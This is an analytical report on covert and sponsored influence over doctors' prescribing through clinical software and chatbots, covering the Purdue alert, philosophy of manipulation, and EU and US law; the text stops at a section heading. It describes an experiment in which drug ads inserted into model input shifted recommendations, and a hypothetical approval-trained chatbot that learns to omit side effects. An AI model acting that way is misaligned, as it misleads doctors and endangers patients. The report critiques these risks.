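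Despite these weaknesses, it is the strongest evidence that a hidden sponsor can change doctors' treatment of real patients through clinical software. The size of the effect may differ with a chatbot, which might be more convincing than a drop-down menu but might also make doctors more suspicious.

### When the advertisement reaches the model

Purdue needed Practice Fusion to build the alert, but with a language model, a sponsor may only need to get an advertisement into the model's input. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in *Ad-verse Effects*, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the experiment.

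The researchers gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, each with a choice of treatments. Sometimes the model saw the case alone, and sometimes it saw a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before it. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. These are averages over all the models and cases. In four cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

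In a subset of responses that the models wrote in their own words, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, though a larger share repeated its claims. A doctor reading an answer that repeated a claim without mentioning the advertisement could mistake the company's claim for the model's own assessment of the evidence.

The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations from one medically acceptable drug to another, and didn't clearly increase recommendations of poor drugs or unproven supplements. This is less alarming for patients' safety, but it makes the influence harder to detect, because the bias appears only when someone compares answers to the same question with and without the advertisement. Acceptable drugs still aren't interchangeable, since one may cost far more than another or have side effects that matter more to a particular patient.

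The experiment compared an advertisement with no advertisement, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the sales pitch. A neutral sentence about the same drug might also have shifted some of the choices. The result also applies only where the model reads the advertisement. OpenEvidence says it keeps advertising separate from its answers, and if so, the result wouldn't apply there.

The researchers didn't measure whether anyone prescribed differently, or whether costs or patients' health changed.

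## When does tailoring become manipulation?

Purdue hid its role from the doctors who saw its pain alert, and most people would call that manipulation. Tailoring is harder to judge, because the chatbot started by answering Dr Adams's doubts about the new blood thinner, as a good teacher would have. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several ways to distinguish tailoring from manipulation, but these give different answers in some of the cases that matter most in medicine.

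### Four cases

In each of these cases, something changes what a doctor prescribes without telling her anything false.

1. A tutor can tell from Adams's questions that she has misread a table and thinks the new blood thinner causes more bleeding than the old one. The tutor starts with that table and then goes through the other results, including the stomach trouble.
2. A hospital wants more of its heart-failure patients to get a drug that guidelines recommend. Its software preselects the drug on the order form for every suitable patient, whoever the doctor is, and she can remove it with a click.
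3. A drug company pays for a chatbot that chooses true facts to answer each doctor's doubts and never mentions the stomach trouble.
4. A software company trains a chatbot to earn good ratings from doctors. Doctors who already like a drug give higher ratings to answers that skip its side effects, so the chatbot learns to skip them. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it.

The hospital's preselected drug is a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or making it much more costly.

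### Five definitions

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is an extreme case, while a road sign warning about deer is not manipulative at all. One of his examples is a health campaign which warns people that they will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative because it frightens people who would not be worried by the actual numbers. He also accepts that a seller can manipulate by drawing attention to a real feature of a product so that it seems far more important than it is.

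Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and her attention is on what is relevant, her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions fit the situation. Manipulating her means trying to move her away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them. A manipulator can do this with true but irrelevant facts, or by deliberately leaving out relevant ones, like a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries. Because the influencer's own view of the ideals is what counts, a sincere advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying, though Noggle doubts that many advertisers are sincere.

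*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately affects someone's decision without her being aware of it, or in a way that defeats assumptions she can normally rely on. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness and target a particular person, which makes the manipulation worse, but only the hiding is essential. In one example, a woman who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking that she admits is a bad idea. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. The articles are accurate and her decision is a better one, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because her friends concealed their plan. They see nothing hidden in frightening pictures on cigarette packets, since everyone understands what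 the pictures are for. They would see hidden influence if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to add the pictures so that smokers would drink instead. Practice Fusion's alert was much like this, because Purdue secretly paid for it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be done openly. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is going on. He also argues that it would be odd if a salesman's trick stopped being manipulative just because the customer noticed it. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons she has to do it. One test is whether the sender would have used the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative by this standard, but he doesn't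 think manipulation is always wrong.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four factors that could make software manipulative: an incentive to change people, intent to do so, covertness, and harm. Its definition uses the first three, calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let an investigator judge a system by its behaviour without first settling whether software can have intentions.

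### Where the verdicts differ

None of these writers discussed exactly these four cases, but their definitions can be applied to them.

| Definition | Tutor | Hospital's preselected drug | Sponsor's choice of true facts | Steering nobody planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein: too little reflection | No | Slightly, if doctors accept it without thinking | Yes | No, because nobody intends it |
| Noggle: an attempt to lead astray | No | No, if the hospital believes in the guideline | Yes, if the company thinks the missing fact matters | No, because nobody intends it |
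| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | No, if doctors understand why it is there | Yes | Not until the company finds out and lets it continue |
| Klenk: indifference to reasons | No | Yes, if the hospital chose it only because it works | Probably | Probably |
| Carroll and colleagues: covert pursuit of an incentive | No | No, if doctors understand why it is there | Yes | Yes |

The tutor passes every test, but a small change would make her fail one. Suppose a colleague learned of Adams's mistake by looking through her prescribing records, then emailed her the relevant trial with the note "thought you might like this". Adams would end up with a truer belief, so Noggle would call it counsel, but Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, for the same reason they would call the articles about calories manipulation.

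Klenk is the hardest on the hospital. His account of manipulation explicitly includes well-meaning designers who care about people's reasons but choose a method for its effectiveness rather than the insight it gives. A doctor can't learn why a drug helps from a ticked box, but could from a reminder that it lowers the risk of death in patients like the one being treated. Designers of clinical software face this choice. *Application of Nudges to Design Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Trinkley, Maestas Duran and colleagues, 2025) describes how a health system in Colorado designed a tool to encourage doctors to prescribe a recommended heart-failure drug. The paper uses a "ladder" that ranks nudges by their power to change behaviour, with preselected options at the top and providing information at the bottom. If the ranking is right, a hospital that wants to meet Klenk's standard may have to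 accept a weaker nudge.

A more worrying suggestion in their table of possible nudges is to remove the record system's standard drug warnings when these would appear just before the hospital's own alert, since the warnings might put doctors off. If the warnings are irrelevant, removing them helps the doctor concentrate. But if they contain something she needs to know, the hospital would be doing what the sponsor did with the stomach trouble.

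The sponsor's chatbot is manipulative on almost any reading, but several of the definitions have gaps that could excuse it. Under Noggle's definition, a marketing manager who honestly thinks the stomach trouble is trivial hasn't manipulated anyone. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes other philosophers who close this gap by asking whether the resulting belief or reason is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Klenk's definition has a different gap. The stroke result is a real reason to prescribe the drug, and the company may have chosen it for exactly that reason, though it ignores the reasons against prescribing. The company is still careless in Klenk's sense if it would just as readily have sent Adams a free lunch, provided the lunch worked.

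The company could also avoid the charge of hidden influence by publishing its rule. As in the Bayesian persuasion model, it could still profit if the doctor knew the rule. Susser and colleagues would then have little to object to, but Noggle could still object because the company knows which patients would benefit and deliberately keeps this from her. Hiding the influence and withholding the facts are separate wrongs, and a "sponsored" notice corrects only the hidden influence.

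The definitions disagree most about the fourth case, because three of them require somebody to intend the influence. They have good reason to, since cold weather, as Sunstein points out, also affects people's choices without making them reflect, and nobody calls that manipulation. But the doctor with the badly trained chatbot misses the same side effects as the doctor with the sponsored one. Susser and colleagues partly address this by also judging "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Engineers know that training on users' approval can produce sycophancy, so a company that does it without checking the results may already be close to meeting that definition.

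Klenk asks why a system uses one influence rather than another. In 2021 he doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most couldn't understand cause and effect. Language models now explain causes and reasons fluently, which makes his doubt less convincing. It matters more whether their training rewards them for showing a doctor what is relevant to her decision or for pleasing her.

### The case for tailoring

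Good teaching adapts to the learner. If the tutor had ignored what Adams believed, she might have spent Adams's two minutes on results Adams already understood. There is also no neutral alternative, since every message leaves something out and has to start somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die, and the surgeon has to mention one of these first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the order on purpose can't be manipulative.

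The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. This doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, doctors will always be subject to some accidental influence, but this doesn't excuse every deliberate attempt to influence them.

A better way to tell a teacher from a salesman is to ask what each would do if the doctor had made the opposite mistake. If Adams had overrated the drug, the tutor would have started with the stomach trouble. The company's chatbot would have said nothing, because a doctor who already intends to prescribe needs no persuading. Both tailor their messages, but only the tutor could ever talk a doctor out of the drug. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require knowing the sender's intentions. It needs some care with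 hospital nudges, which often push in one direction for a good reason, that doctors underuse a treatment. Even then, an honest nudge shouldn't appear when the treatment doesn't suit the patient.

### Do nudges improve care?

Hospitals defend nudges mainly by pointing to their results. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudges that prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about what they wanted from treatment. Clinicians often put off these conversations because they lack time or fear causing distress. Most of the nudges were reminders, alerts or other ways of making the issue more noticeable.

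After excluding two studies with an outsized influence on the result, Poco and colleagues found that nudges multiplied the odds of a documented conversation by 3.3. In randomised trials, which are more reliable, the figure was 2.2. If 20% of patients had a documented conversation without the nudge, multiplying the odds by 2.2 would raise that share to about 35%. Nudges alone multiplied the odds by 1.9, and by 4.0 when hospitals combined them with other measures such as training for clinicians, so some of the benefit probably came from ordinary teaching.

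The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a fall in the odds to a nearly twentyfold rise. A note in the record also doesn't prove that the conversation was good. Only two studies measured the quality of communication, though both found an improvement. Referrals to palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, rose significantly in just five of the 19 studies that measured them, and none of the five studies that measured length of hospital stay found a change. Nudges probably change what clinicians write down, but their effect on what happens to patients is much less certain.

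*Implementation and Evaluation of Two Nudges in a Hospital's Electronic Prescribing System* (Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2022) tested two messages meant to persuade doctors in Birmingham, England, to choose the cheaper of two nearly identical brands of a drug for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. A doctor who selected the more expensive brand saw a message and had to tick a box to continue. For six months the message gave the percentage difference in price, and for the next six it gave the amount the National Health Service could save each year by switching. Neither message had a detectable effect on prescribing. With the first, doctors prescribed the more expensive brand an average of 0.77 times a day, compared with the 0.60 predicted from the earlier pattern. That increase could be chance, but the message is unlikely to have reduced prescriptions of that brand by more than about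 14%.

Khanal and colleagues suggest that doctors may have ticked the box without reading the message, resented the pressure, found the message confusing, or thought cost should not affect decisions about individual patients. But when a team elsewhere added the price of a blood test and the hospital's annual spending on it to the order form, doctors ordered significantly fewer tests than in the year before. A hospital that justifies a nudge by its benefits therefore needs evidence from its own wards, because a similar nudge may have worked elsewhere for reasons that don't apply to it.

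### Can experts look after themselves?

Doctors may need less protection than shoppers or voters, because they know that drug companies want to sell them things and they are trained to judge evidence. Two cases offer some support for this. Practice Fusion's alert had little apparent effect on doctors who already had experience with long-acting opioids, and a message that interrupted doctors in Birmingham in the middle of a prescription did not sway them.

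But unlike Practice Fusion's alert, the Birmingham message was open about its purpose. Experts, like everyone else, rely on assumptions they can't keep checking, such as that nobody has paid to shape the software in their clinic. A doctor's training in spotting bad trials doesn't help her spot a secret contract.

A doctor could protect herself by distrusting everything on her screen, but she would then discount advice meant to teach her as much as advice meant to serve a sponsor. She would lose the benefit of good advice, as the Danish physicians did when they discounted useful AI predictions.

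Klenk adds a moral objection. If influence counts as manipulation only when the victim fails to notice it, victims who could have noticed seem partly to blame, and the obvious remedy is to train them to be more alert. He thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place. A company that tries to mislead ten doctors treats them all the same way, even if nine see through it.

### What the patient is owed

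Suppose Adams knows all about the sponsor and agrees to tailored answers in return for a free tool. Sunstein holds that a person's consent can justify manipulating her. Adams's consent might be enough if the chatbot recommended restaurants, but here a patient who hasn't agreed to anything will take the drug. Adams can waive protections that exist for her own sake, but she can't waive the patient's claim to a doctor who decides with the patient's interests in mind, just as a trustee can't gamble with the trust's money.

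The welfare objection to manipulation also changes when a doctor's decision affects a patient. In his earlier essay, Sunstein traces this objection to the idea, which he associates with John Stuart Mill, that people usually know best what is good for them. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes the problem as displacing the choices of the person whose life is directly at stake. In a clinic, that person is the patient. The doctor has expertise and may know the patient well, but she can't claim the special authority that people have over their own lives.

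This gives a hospital a better excuse for nudging doctors than it would have for nudging patients. Nudging a doctor doesn't overrule anyone's judgement about their own life, and if the hospital refrained out of respect for doctors' independence, some patients might miss a drug that would help them. Even a nudge that is manipulative in Klenk's sense could then be justified. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein accepts that a manipulative act can be good, and gives the example of a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health.

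This excuse has limits because a hospital knows what helps the average patient, but a particular patient with heart failure may care more about avoiding a side effect than about a small gain in life expectancy. Trinkley and colleagues therefore recommend involving patients in the design of such tools, even though only clinicians will see them. In Birmingham, some patients couldn't take the cheaper brand because they had reacted badly to it before, so their doctors needed to be able to override the message.

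A drug company can make the same appeal to patients' interests, and sometimes it will be right. If Adams's doubts are mistaken, a few well-chosen facts could get her patients a better drug. But influence can be manipulative even when the result is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation can be justified on balance but still count as a wrong, so it would be better to reach the same result without it. The company could have done so by telling Adams everything. If the drug still looked better once she knew about the stomach trouble, the full account would probably have persuaded her too. If the drug no longer looked better, her patients had good reason to want her to know about the stomach trouble.

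Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can make a patient's consent to treatment invalid. Adams may honestly tell her patient everything she knows about the drug, and the patient may agree to take it. Adams hasn't manipulated her by any of the five definitions, but the patient has still agreed without hearing about the stomach trouble, because a company kept it from Adams. Whether this makes the patient's consent invalid is debatable. Adams's own consent to the sponsorship doesn't affect the answer, because it doesn't inform the patient about the stomach trouble.

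### What the definitions have in common

Manipulation may never have a single agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shlomo Cohen's view that the word covers a cluster of loosely related practices with no sharp boundary, and Sunstein also doubts that one definition can cover everything. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than working out which features of an influence make people suspicious and whether those features are really a problem.

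A message in clinical software meets all five definitions of manipulation if the sender aims to change the doctor's decision for its own ends, hides this from her, leaves out facts it knows matter to the decision, and would have used any other message that worked equally well. Purdue's alert met all four conditions, although it was the same for every doctor.

The definitions also agree that for an influence to be acceptable, the doctor must know who is trying to influence her and why. The sender must choose facts because they are relevant to the patient's treatment, include those that count against its own preference, and leave the doctor free to weigh them. A tutor who meets these conditions can tailor her lesson to Adams to any degree.

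## What does the law say about covert influence on clinicians?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law against manipulating doctors. A hidden message to a doctor is illegal only for a more specific reason, usually because a company paid for it or because it promotes a medicine misleadingly. The law therefore deals better with secret payments than with software that learned to steer doctors without anyone paying for it.

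An alert like Practice Fusion's, which a drug company secretly funds, differs from a chatbot whose maker trains it to maximise how often doctors follow its recommendations. No drug company pays for the chatbot. It learns that Adams responds to the stroke result and Brook to the bleeding result, and that both are more likely to agree if it leaves out the stomach trouble.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

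The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. It binds companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines set out several conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply.

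The EU AI Act's ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). True statements can qualify, because the guidelines count misleading information as deceptive, and an answer about a drug's safety can mislead by leaving out its most common side effect. Tailoring alone doesn't qualify. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so it can cover a chatbot that learned manipulative techniques in training.

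The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. That means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The wording comes from EU consumer law, which doesn't protect people acting in their profession, but the AI Act protects any "person", including a doctor at work. Distortion could be hard to prove. The pain alert added less than one Medicare claim per doctor per year, so an investigator could show that it changed prescribing overall but be unable to identify any prescription it changed. The article also covers a "group of persons", which may make statistical evidence more useful.

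Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the person whose decision was distorted, so harm to patients counts. An opioid addiction would surely be significant, but a few weeks of stomach trouble might not be. A system that only moves doctors from one acceptable drug to a more expensive one, as the advertisements in the *Ad-verse Effects* experiment mostly did, would probably not be banned.

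Two other passages in the Act's preamble narrow it further. Under the first, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The second excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Practice Fusion's alert followed fixed rules, so the Act might not have covered it at all.

### High-risk medical software in the EU

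The AI Act permits high-risk systems but sets requirements for them. Medical software is high-risk if it uses AI, counts as a medical device, and needs an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that recommends treatment for individual patients usually meets these conditions, though a tool that only searches the medical literature may not.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices, a year later than planned, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes substantially. The law doesn't define "substantially", as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that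 its maker updates every few weeks would stay exempt.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, explain its limitations to the hospital, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. It must also record what the system is "designed to optimise for", which is the requirement most likely to expose the adoption-trained chatbot. But that record goes into technical documentation for regulators, so a doctor could use the system for years without learning what its maker trained it to do.

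### Advertising medicines to professionals in the EU

A 2001 EU directive governs advertising to people who prescribe or supply medicines. Advertising must present a medicine objectively, without exaggeration, and agree with its official product information. Any written material a company uses to promote a medicine to doctors must be complete enough for them to form their own opinion of the medicine's value. The company may offer them only gifts that are inexpensive and relevant to their work. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement directive in December 2025, but the 2001 rules remain in force until the new ones apply.

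These rules fit the sponsored chatbot better than the AI Act does, because they don't require proof of harm. If a drug company pays for an answer that tells Adams about strokes but omits stomach trouble, the answer is probably unlawful because it is incomplete. The company could still tailor the emphasis by putting strokes first for Adams and bleeding first for Brook, as long as each answer is balanced.

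In 2009, the EU's highest court ruled that information about a product can count as advertising even when it comes from someone with no connection to the manufacturer. The case concerned a Danish journalist who had praised a rosehip powder. A national court must decide whether the information was designed to promote the product. The adoption-trained chatbot would be a difficult case, because its maker wants doctors to follow its advice whichever drug it recommends.

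### Kickbacks in the United States

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully give or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending treatment covered by a federal programme such as Medicare. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors used the statute against Practice Fusion.

Under the statute, a drug company that paid a chatbot's maker to choose true facts for each doctor could be guilty even if every patient benefited, because the crime is the payment. For the same reason, the statute doesn't cover the adoption-trained chatbot.

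The line between advertising and a kickback is less clear. In April 2025, in *United States v. Sorensen*, a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the conviction of a man who sold orthopaedic braces and had paid marketing firms to find customers. The firms sent doctors draft orders to sign, but the doctors decided independently and turned most of them down. The court held that the payments were for marketing, not referrals. A platform that sells labelled ads could rely on this reasoning. A company that hid a sponsor's message in a doctor's own record system would find that harder, because the message looks like impartial advice. No court has decided that question, because Practice Fusion reached an agreement with prosecutors instead of going to trial.

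### US rules on drug promotion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires prescription drug advertisements to balance benefits against risks and to disclose facts material to their claims. An advertisement can therefore be illegal even if every sentence in it is true. The rules bind the drug's manufacturer and distributors, including when they act through someone else. They cover advertisements aimed at doctors as well as the public. If the drug's manufacturer had paid for the chatbot's answers to Adams and Brook, those answers would very likely break the rules.

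The FDA judges each promotional message separately. A company could send two doctors different messages, each with the required account of side effects, and comply with the rules. Companies must send the FDA a copy of most promotional material when they first use it, but the agency doesn't normally approve it beforehand. This system works for leaflets, but a chatbot that wrote a new message for every doctor would produce far too many for officials to read, and they could detect the tailoring only by comparing messages.

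Without a drug company behind it, the adoption-trained chatbot falls outside these rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, could still act if the chatbot's maker had promised impartial answers. The commission asks whether a practice would mislead a reasonable member of its intended audience, and under its 1983 policy, it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of their knowledge. Doctors' expertise could therefore make deception harder to establish, even when they had no reason to look for the missing information.

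### When must software explain itself?

FDA also regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for clinicians from device regulation if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and published studies.
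3. It supports clinicians' decisions with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026. The current version, dated 29 January, is more permissive about software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is medically appropriate. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if it meets the other conditions.

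The fourth condition comes closest to addressing selective facts. FDA recommends that, to meet it, software describe in plain language how it arrives at its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. Its inputs should not "omit material information". A chatbot that concealed the stomach trouble would fall short. FDA also says software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because automation bias increases when people lack time to consider other information. But it still hasn't specified which decisions are urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Adams's choice of blood thinner may not count as urgent, even though she may have only two minutes to make it.

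The guidance is weak protection against covert influence. The four conditions are law, but the guidance isn't binding, and developers can decide for themselves that their software is exempt. FDA's recommended disclosures include the software's medical purpose but not who paid for it. FDA also doesn't treat tailoring to the doctor as a warning sign. Its examples of exempt software include order sets, which are ready-made groups of treatments and tests, tailored to "clinician preference". There are good reasons to allow this, since a surgeon may want the same orders after every operation, but it means that software can adapt to the doctor without losing its exemption.

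If software fails a condition, it counts as a medical device, and FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. That evidence might not reveal a bias toward one of two acceptable drugs. The guidance also doesn't address the labelling rules for decision support that a drug company distributes.

### The end of AI "model cards"

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as one that warns that a patient may have sepsis, has had to offer users 31 pieces of information about that tool. They include who developed it, who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs.

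ONC is abolishing this requirement, often called the "model card", and a duty to manage the tools' risks on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The change is part of a broader deregulatory rule called HTI-5. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still drops the model cards.

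Under a separate requirement, described in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software has had to be able to show who funded the technical development of alerts based on clinical research or guidelines. HTI-5's removal of the model cards concerns predictive tools, so this older requirement may survive. An earlier version was already in force while the pain alert was running, but the doctors still didn't know that Purdue had paid for it.

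Even the model cards would not have covered much of what doctors now use. They applied only to tools supplied as part of certified record software, so a doctor who opened a separate chatbot on her phone had no right to one. They also disclosed who funded a tool, but not how its messages varied from one doctor to another.

### Payments that nobody has to report

The Open Payments law requires drug and device makers to disclose what they give to physicians, teaching hospitals and, since 2021, some other clinicians, including nurse practitioners, but not what they pay software companies. Purdue had to disclose a lunch for a doctor but not the nearly $1 million it agreed to pay for the pain alert. The law also doesn't cover advertising that funds a free clinical tool, because the drug company pays the platform and not the doctor.

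### Why the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law

A state could try to prevent tailoring by restricting the data it depends on. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of what individual doctors prescribed, and drug companies from using those records for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Maine and New Hampshire had similar laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* (2011), one federal appeals court upheld the Maine and New Hampshire laws and another struck down Vermont's, so the Supreme Court took the Vermont case to settle the disagreement.

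In June 2011 the Court ruled 6–3 against Vermont. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", according to the Free Speech Center's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The law's main flaw was singling out particular speakers and messages. Researchers could use the records, and so could state-backed educators who encouraged doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs, but drug companies could not use them to sell brand-name ones. The Court therefore held Vermont to a demanding standard of justification, which the state did not meet.

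Vermont argued that the law protected doctors' privacy, spared them harassment by sales representatives, and improved care while lowering its cost. Kennedy replied that a state can't restrict speech because it finds the speech too persuasive, and that this rule applies fully when the audience is as sophisticated as doctors. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw the law as ordinary business regulation, much like the rules the FDA already enforces.

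Kennedy's point about sophistication is less convincing when doctors don't know who is behind a message, as with Practice Fusion's alert. The drug companies in *Sorrell* did not hide who they were, so the Court didn't have to consider covert influence.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the ruling protects. Arnold & Porter, the law firm that represented the drug industry's trade association in the case, titled its announcement *Supreme Court Holds that Pharmaceutical Company Promotion Is Entitled to Full First Amendment Protection* (2011). That goes further than the Court did, since Kennedy wrote that Vermont would lose even under the more lenient test for commercial speech. The ruling leaves governments free to punish misleading advertising and kickbacks. Kennedy also suggested that Vermont would have had a better case with a broad privacy law that allowed disclosure in only a few narrow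 circumstances.

European doctors already have something like the protection Vermont wanted. Under EU data protection law, a doctor can object to any company's use of her personal data for direct marketing, including any profile it has built of her, and the company must then stop. She doesn't have to show that the marketing would mislead her.

### How the two cases come out

| Rule | Secretly paid alert | Unpaid chatbot trained for adoption |
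|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Only if the alert counts as AI and significant harm is likely | Possibly, if significant harm is likely |
| EU high-risk duties, from August 2028 | Safety duties if the alert counts as AI, but no duty to tell doctors who paid | Regulators could see the training goal, but doctors need not be told |
| EU medicine advertising rules | Illegal if incomplete or misleading | Probably don't apply |
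| US Anti-Kickback Statute | Probably illegal if a federal programme pays for the drug | Doesn't apply |
| FDA promotion rules | Illegal if it omits important facts | Don't apply |
| FDA's exemption for decision support | Could lose it by omitting material facts | Could lose it by omitting material facts |
| US certified-record rules, from 28 December 2026 | Funding information may still be required | No model card required |
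| US payment disclosure | No report required | Nothing to report |

Several of these rules make a paid alert illegal, but they can be enforced only if somebody discovers the payment. The maker of an unpaid chatbot may be open about how it was trained, since "doctors follow our recommendations 80% of the time" sounds like a selling point, but few American rules restrict what such training can lead the chatbot to omit.

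Neither legal system deals directly with messages that differ from one doctor to another. To detect this, officials would need to compare what Adams and Brook each saw, but no American rule requires the maker of an exempt tool to keep the tool's answers. The EU's logging duty might help, but it is meant for tracing risks and malfunctions, and a regulator would still have to know to look for tailoring.

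### Should there be new rules?

ONC's case for deregulation is that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and other bodies already deal with unsafe algorithms. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. ONC's arguments are reasonable objections to a label meant for busy doctors, but most public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that their real readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability (HTI-5)* calls the cards some of the only federal transparency protections for AI in healthcare.

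ONC's argument that others will handle the risk is weak for covert influence. ONC cites FDA oversight, but FDA exempts much of the software in question. ONC also cites the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare, which protects patients from unequal treatment based on race, sex, age or disability and does not address who sponsored an alert.

Opponents of limits on data argue that tailoring messages helps patients. In its brief in *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc., et al*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that prescribing records let companies direct information to people who could benefit from a drug. That is sometimes true, and a law against adapting messages to a doctor's beliefs would also forbid much good teaching. Such a law would probably fail in an American court too, since it would restrict true speech for being persuasive.

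Rules that require disclosure have a better chance in court. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require advertisers to state plain, uncontroversial facts. Congress could extend Open Payments to cover what drug companies pay the makers of clinical software. This would have exposed the Purdue contract to journalists and rival companies even if no doctor looked it up. Since drug companies already file these reports, the extra cost should be modest. The change would not cover the unpaid chatbot, which would need a different rule, such as a duty to tell hospitals what the system was trained to maximise and to keep its answers for inspection.

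Inspection can reveal what a company wouldn't put on a label. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and it pays the companies involved partly from the savings from denials. According to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and described by Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. The public knows this only because Medicare kept records and a lawsuit forced it to release them.

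## Which safeguards reduce covert influence, and how well do they work?

The law leaves gaps, so protecting doctors from covert influence also depends on how companies build these systems, how outsiders test them, and how doctors use them. Researchers have tested several safeguards, but mostly on shoppers, students and the models themselves. Some popular ones, including the "sponsored" label, had little effect.

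### Keeping the sponsor out of the answer

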